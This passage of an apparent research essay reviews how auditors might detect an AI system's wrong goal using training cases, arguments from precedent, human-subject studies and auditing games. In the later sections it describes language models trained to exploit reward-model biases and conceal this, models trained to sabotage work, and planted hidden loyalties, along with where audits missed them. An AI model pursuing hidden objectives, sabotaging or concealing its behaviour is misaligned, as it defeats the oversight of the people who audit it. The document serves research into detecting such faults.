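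The models seldom invented factors but often left real ones out. Some omissions were harmless, because a good argument doesn't need every fact, but others removed the point of the argument. For example, when Llama 3 8B wrote for the plaintiff, it failed to mention that she had restricted what outsiders could disclose, a fact that set her case apart from the precedent she was trying to distinguish. Omissions are worse than inventions for an auditor, who can check an invented factor against the case but won't notice a missing one unless they compare the two cases themselves.

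Most models also produced arguments when the cases gave no basis for one. The distilled DeepSeek model's reasoning included a reminder to stop if the cases had no factor in common, but then stated that they had two. The effect is much like that of empty downplaying in AF-CBA, where a proponent can defend any prediction. These tests date from May 2025, so an auditor should measure the failure again in whatever model she uses. She could include precedents that share no factors with the focus case and count how often the model still produces an argument.

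### Citing a case and relying on it

An auditor might instead ask the audited model which cases it relied on. The model cannot look up its training cases, but researchers have tested such reports on material in the prompt, where they can remove material and rerun the model. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which of several documents would change its answer most if removed. The model picked the right document on only 26% of 200 questions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes omissions, where a model leaves out material that influenced its answer, from false attributions, where it names material that had no influence. The paper also reports that counterfactual training makes models better at identifying what they used.

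Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's legal verdicts depend on the authority it names. They told seven open models to name the law, precedent or contract clause behind each verdict, and the models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers. The researchers then replaced that authority. In one test, the models had to say whether a confidentiality agreement contained a certain obligation, and the researchers substituted an unrelated obligation. This changed the correct answer for 12 agreements, but the models changed their verdicts on those agreements only 50% to 67% of the time. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, since the models' overall accuracy on the agreements was between 58% and 77%.

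In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited American case with "Doe v. Roe". The models' answers changed at most 22% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the surrounding text stayed the same and may have been enough to determine the answer. They recognize that a careful lawyer might not have changed her answer either.

A correct citation is weak evidence that the cited case affected the output. An auditor can test for an effect by deleting the case from the prompt and rerunning the model, but if the case was in the training data, the test requires retraining the model without it.

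### Blind spots that the auditor shares

The audited model and the auditor's model may have learned from much of the same text and may overlook the same facts. In the maze audit, the corner-seeking agent passed when the list of factors left out the cheese, so the most dangerous omission is the fact the agent has learned to ignore.

Some evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three frontier models as judges of step-by-step reasoning. All three gave high marks for completeness even when a substantial part of the reasoning was missing. A judge with this tendency could easily approve an argument that leaves out a distinction. But the experiment compared judges with one another, so it does not show how often a judge misses the same things as the model it is auditing.

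Zhang and Ashley found that in each of two models from different developers, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, one internal feature was the best single indicator of two factors: that the information was obtainable elsewhere, and that the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum. A lawyer would separate these factors because only the second is the plaintiff's own doing. The models may also separate them by combining several features, and nobody has tested whether the overlap affects their outputs.

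An auditor can reduce the risk by collecting factors from models with different developers and from people who know the task. She can also test each model on pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. Bench-Capon's welfare benefit would be a demanding test, since the experimenter knows all six conditions. A model could propose factors from the decided applications, and the experimenter would check whether they reflect that distance counts in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients.

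### Repositories of judged cases

An auditor cannot determine how a hard case should be decided from a list of factors alone, even a complete one. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose collecting judgments on such cases in advance, to guide AI systems by examples as well as by general principles. They began with requests for legal advice.

They gathered 33 questions, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what legal strategy to adopt. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer were appropriate and what their opinions depended on, such as whether children play the games or whether the advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each question that changed one of these factors at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate five possible responses to each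 variant, from a refusal to a detailed answer with specific facts, and correct variants that make no sense.

Caputo compares this approach with giving a model a written constitution, a list of principles to follow. A model's interpretation of an instruction like "be fair" comes from its training data, and its makers cannot easily predict what it will take fairness to require. Judged cases let people choose what the word means, which should make the model's decisions more predictable. When Caputo wrote most of his essay in 2024, nobody had used the approach to train a language model. He has since begun working with the team that proposed it.

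The variants are the most valuable part for an audit, because changing one dimension at a time is a good way to produce separating cases. Suppose the developers of the maze agent had judged two variants of their training maze and recorded {cheese}: go and {corner}: stay. These two precedents settle all four combinations of cheese and corner. An agent that runs to the bare corner and ignores the cheese contradicts both precedents, whereas the training cases alone left both decisions open. The judges may also have to decide a question they had not considered before, like Hart's official when he meets a toy car in the park. The auditor then has a standard that did not exist when the developers trained the system.

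The ratings would need some work before a formal model could use them. The result model requires one of two outcomes and a direction for each dimension, whereas the public gives scores from 1 to 5 on how appropriate or harmful a response is. People will also disagree, so an auditor who turns each rating into a precedent may get an inconsistent case base. The reasons the experts gave in their discussions could help.

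Feng and colleagues want to steer systems with their cases, and steering can interfere with auditing. If developers train a model on the repository, the model can agree with every case in it and still have learned the wrong rule. An auditor would have to keep some judged variants secret, preferably ones that vary something the training cases held constant. Steering also calls for cases that resemble what users will ask, while an auditor may learn most from odd cases that users would rarely send, such as a maze with the cheese far from any corner.

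## Studies of people who audit with training cases

A secret set of judged cases can contradict what an agent does, but an auditor must notice the contradiction and recognize it as a fault. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with ordinary classifiers, showing people similar training examples beside a model's output. Such examples might make people more willing to accept correct outputs or better at rejecting incorrect ones, and an auditor mainly needs the second effect. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, calls the opposite by its usual name, overreliance, which includes accepting an AI system's incorrect output.

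### Similar examples beside a wrong answer

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, asked 349 people to judge a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Some saw each reading beside the three most similar training images, and the others saw three unrelated digits. Participants rated whether each reading was correct from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Wrong readings received higher average ratings from people who saw the similar images, at 1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second. Ratings of right readings hardly differed between the groups.

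The training cases therefore made errors look slightly more acceptable, although most people still recognized them as errors. In one example, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the similar training images were zeros that looked like sixes. Ford and colleagues suspect that people became more lenient because the network seemed to be working consistently from misleading data. An engineer would want to know that the data were misleading, but this also gives an auditor a reason to excuse the output. Trust in the system fell once the error rate rose above about 4%, and showing the similar images had no effect on it.

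People identify more errors when they know the task. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) gave 96 English speakers similar images for familiar digits and for the digits of Kannada, an Indian script. People identified 77% of the errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, and they rated the images as fairly helpful even for the Kannada errors. Everyone saw the images, so the experiment can't show whether they helped or hurt. But the images did not make up for not knowing which differences in shape turn one digit into another.

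For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with a model's help. People accepted more wrong predictions when they saw scores for how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. Showing them two similar training cases, with the model's predictions and the true labels, reduced overreliance, and people working with the model did better than people or the model alone.

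One reason was that the examples could signal that a prediction was unreliable, for instance when the model had been wrong about a similar case. That signal would be missing in goal misgeneralization, where the model may have handled every training case correctly. The sample was also small, and 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues mention an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples worked less well than feature scores, so the advantage of examples is not settled.

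### Examples that look similar to people

Two images that are close together in a network's internal representation may look different to a person. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to correct this. They asked crowdworkers which of two images looked more like a third, then trained a network on these judgments as well as class labels. Other participants classified new images with the help of one training example from each class, without seeing the network's answer.

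| Examples that people saw | Correct, butterfly or moth | Correct, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, network trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from the predicted class and farthest from the other, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from the predicted class and farthest from the other, network trained on human judgments | 97.8% | 90.0% |

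For butterflies and moths, the ordinary network's nearest examples were worse than random ones. Examples from the network trained on human judgments helped a great deal in both tasks.

The selection method in the last two rows steers people towards the network's answer. This raised accuracy because ordinary networks classified about 97% of these images correctly. When a network is wrong, the method steers people towards the error, so the condition with the highest scores is the least suitable for an audit.

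Liu and colleagues also warn against choosing the examples with a separate model of human similarity, because the result then "becomes persuasion rather than justification". Strange-looking examples may be the evidence an auditor needs. If a network groups mazes by what is in the corner, its nearest examples will look odd to someone thinking about cheese, and more natural-looking examples would hide the problem. Training on human judgments also produces a different network, so it does not help audit an existing one.

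### Trust and fairness are different from catching errors

People can like an explanation even if it does not help them find faults. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed training examples to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a program guesses what people are drawing. According to *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, people who saw similar examples felt they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Contrasting examples did not always improve opinions of the program, because they exposed its limitations, which is why an auditor should prefer them.

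Ratings of fairness are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When Reuben Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation, the one that cited a past case got the lowest ratings. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people gave some of the lowest fairness ratings to case-based explanations that exposed a bias in the model. Those low ratings may mean that the explanations worked, since people may have been objecting to the bias itself.

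More recent studies concern written explanations and advice rather than training cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while clickable sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations did not significantly change how well people distinguished good advice from bad, but questions from the AI did.

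These results suggest changing how an auditor reads an argument from precedent. The software could put the opponent's distinction as a question ("The cheese was in the corner in the cited maze, but it isn't here. Does that matter?") and withhold the proponent's reply until the auditor has answered. Otherwise, a fluent reply might persuade the auditor that the difference is harmless.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has mentioned

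In most of these experiments, people judged single outputs, but an auditor looking for a wrong goal has to find a general fault without knowing what it is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing this task.

The researchers trained image classifiers on data in which an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, always accompanied one class. To check that a classifier had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted a classifier as faulty if this switched more than 85% of the images to the signal's class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

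Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the classifiers might rely on irrelevant signals and gave the other group no warning. They tested three kinds of explanation: a map of the most important pixels, scores for named concepts, and a list of training images ranked by influence functions. In a control condition, people saw only the predictions.

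None of the explanations helped people detect the faulty classifiers if they had not been told what kind of fault to look for. When they had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible. The influential training images did not help in either case.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a wrong goal by reading a list of influential cases. It is slightly more encouraging for argument from precedent, which names features as the concept scores do. But both methods require someone to have already listed the feature, whether that is the irrelevant signal as a concept or the corner as a factor. Adebayo and colleagues also advise computing influence rankings for an input that contains the suspected signal, so their method also depends on the auditor choosing an informative test case.

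### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this.

Four teams investigated the model. The three with its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The game does not show how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams also had the weights.

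Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) offers better evidence on this point, because AI agents can play the same game many times with different tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixed on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do less well on other models.

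The training data in this game was unusually informative because it included synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) uses the same collection. An auditor who noticed that the model kept putting chocolate in recipes could search for chocolate and find a document describing the bias. That is more like finding a statute than working out a rule from precedents. In the cheese mazes, by contrast, no training record describes the goal the agent learned.

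Auditors may also be able to work without the training data. In 2026 researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, that they had given auditing agents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Without access to the training data, these agents found the root cause of the same model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools.

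A later game tested whether a person would notice sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. The auditor used the transcripts and the agent's reports to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

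The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts. The auditor recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This supports reading individual decisions closely, although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the auditor was reading the models' behaviour rather than their training cases.

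### A direct test of arguments from precedent

No one has tested whether arguments from precedent help people find a wrong goal. Peters and colleagues, one of whom co-invented the argument game AF-CBA, wrote in 2026 that AF-CBA still needed a "systematic user study". They do not know whether experts find its arguments more intuitive than decision trees. A study for auditors would also need to measure whether people find faults, since an intuitive argument may only make them more comfortable with a wrong output.

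The mazes would be a good place to start. Suppose that in every training maze the cheese is in the upper right corner, on a dish and on a red tile. An agent could learn to seek the cheese, the corner, the dish or the tile. The experimenter would train many agents, varying which of the four is most conspicuous to the agent, and then test each agent in mazes where the four are in different places to determine its goal. Auditors would see every maze redrawn in the same plain style, so they could not guess the goal from the drawing.

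All auditors would know the intended task and watch the same runs. As in the test proposed for the welfare-benefit networks, one group would see nothing else. Each of the other groups would also see either the nearest training mazes, the mazes that an attribution method ranked highest, or an argument from precedent with its distinctions. The experimenter could vary how often the auditors see an agent run past the cheese to an empty corner, to test whether arguments help most when such runs are rare.

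Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, point out that examples leave people to infer the underlying rule, whereas explicit rules help them identify the decisive factors. An argument from precedent that mentions the corner, the dish and the tile gives auditors a list of features to suspect. To isolate this advantage, the experimenter should give the list separately to half of every group. If the arguments help only the auditors without the list, their value comes from naming the features rather than from citing precedents.

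Each auditor would first describe in their own words the goal the agent was pursuing, then choose among the four goals and predict the agent's behaviour in new mazes. Guessing would give the right choice 25% of the time if the four goals were equally common. The written answer is a harder test because the auditor must think of the goal unaided. As with the benefit networks, the score should also count false alarms about sound agents.

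The study would need more people than most earlier experiments had. If each auditor judged one agent, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in correctly named goals would take about 80 auditors per group by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290.

The next studies could use language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not disclose when asked. To test argument from precedent, the experimenter would need each model's training data and would have to choose models that learned the behaviour from examples rather than from documents describing it. AI agents could first try out the different kinds of explanation at little expense. The final test would still need people, because Anthropic found that its agents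 sometimes fail in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation.
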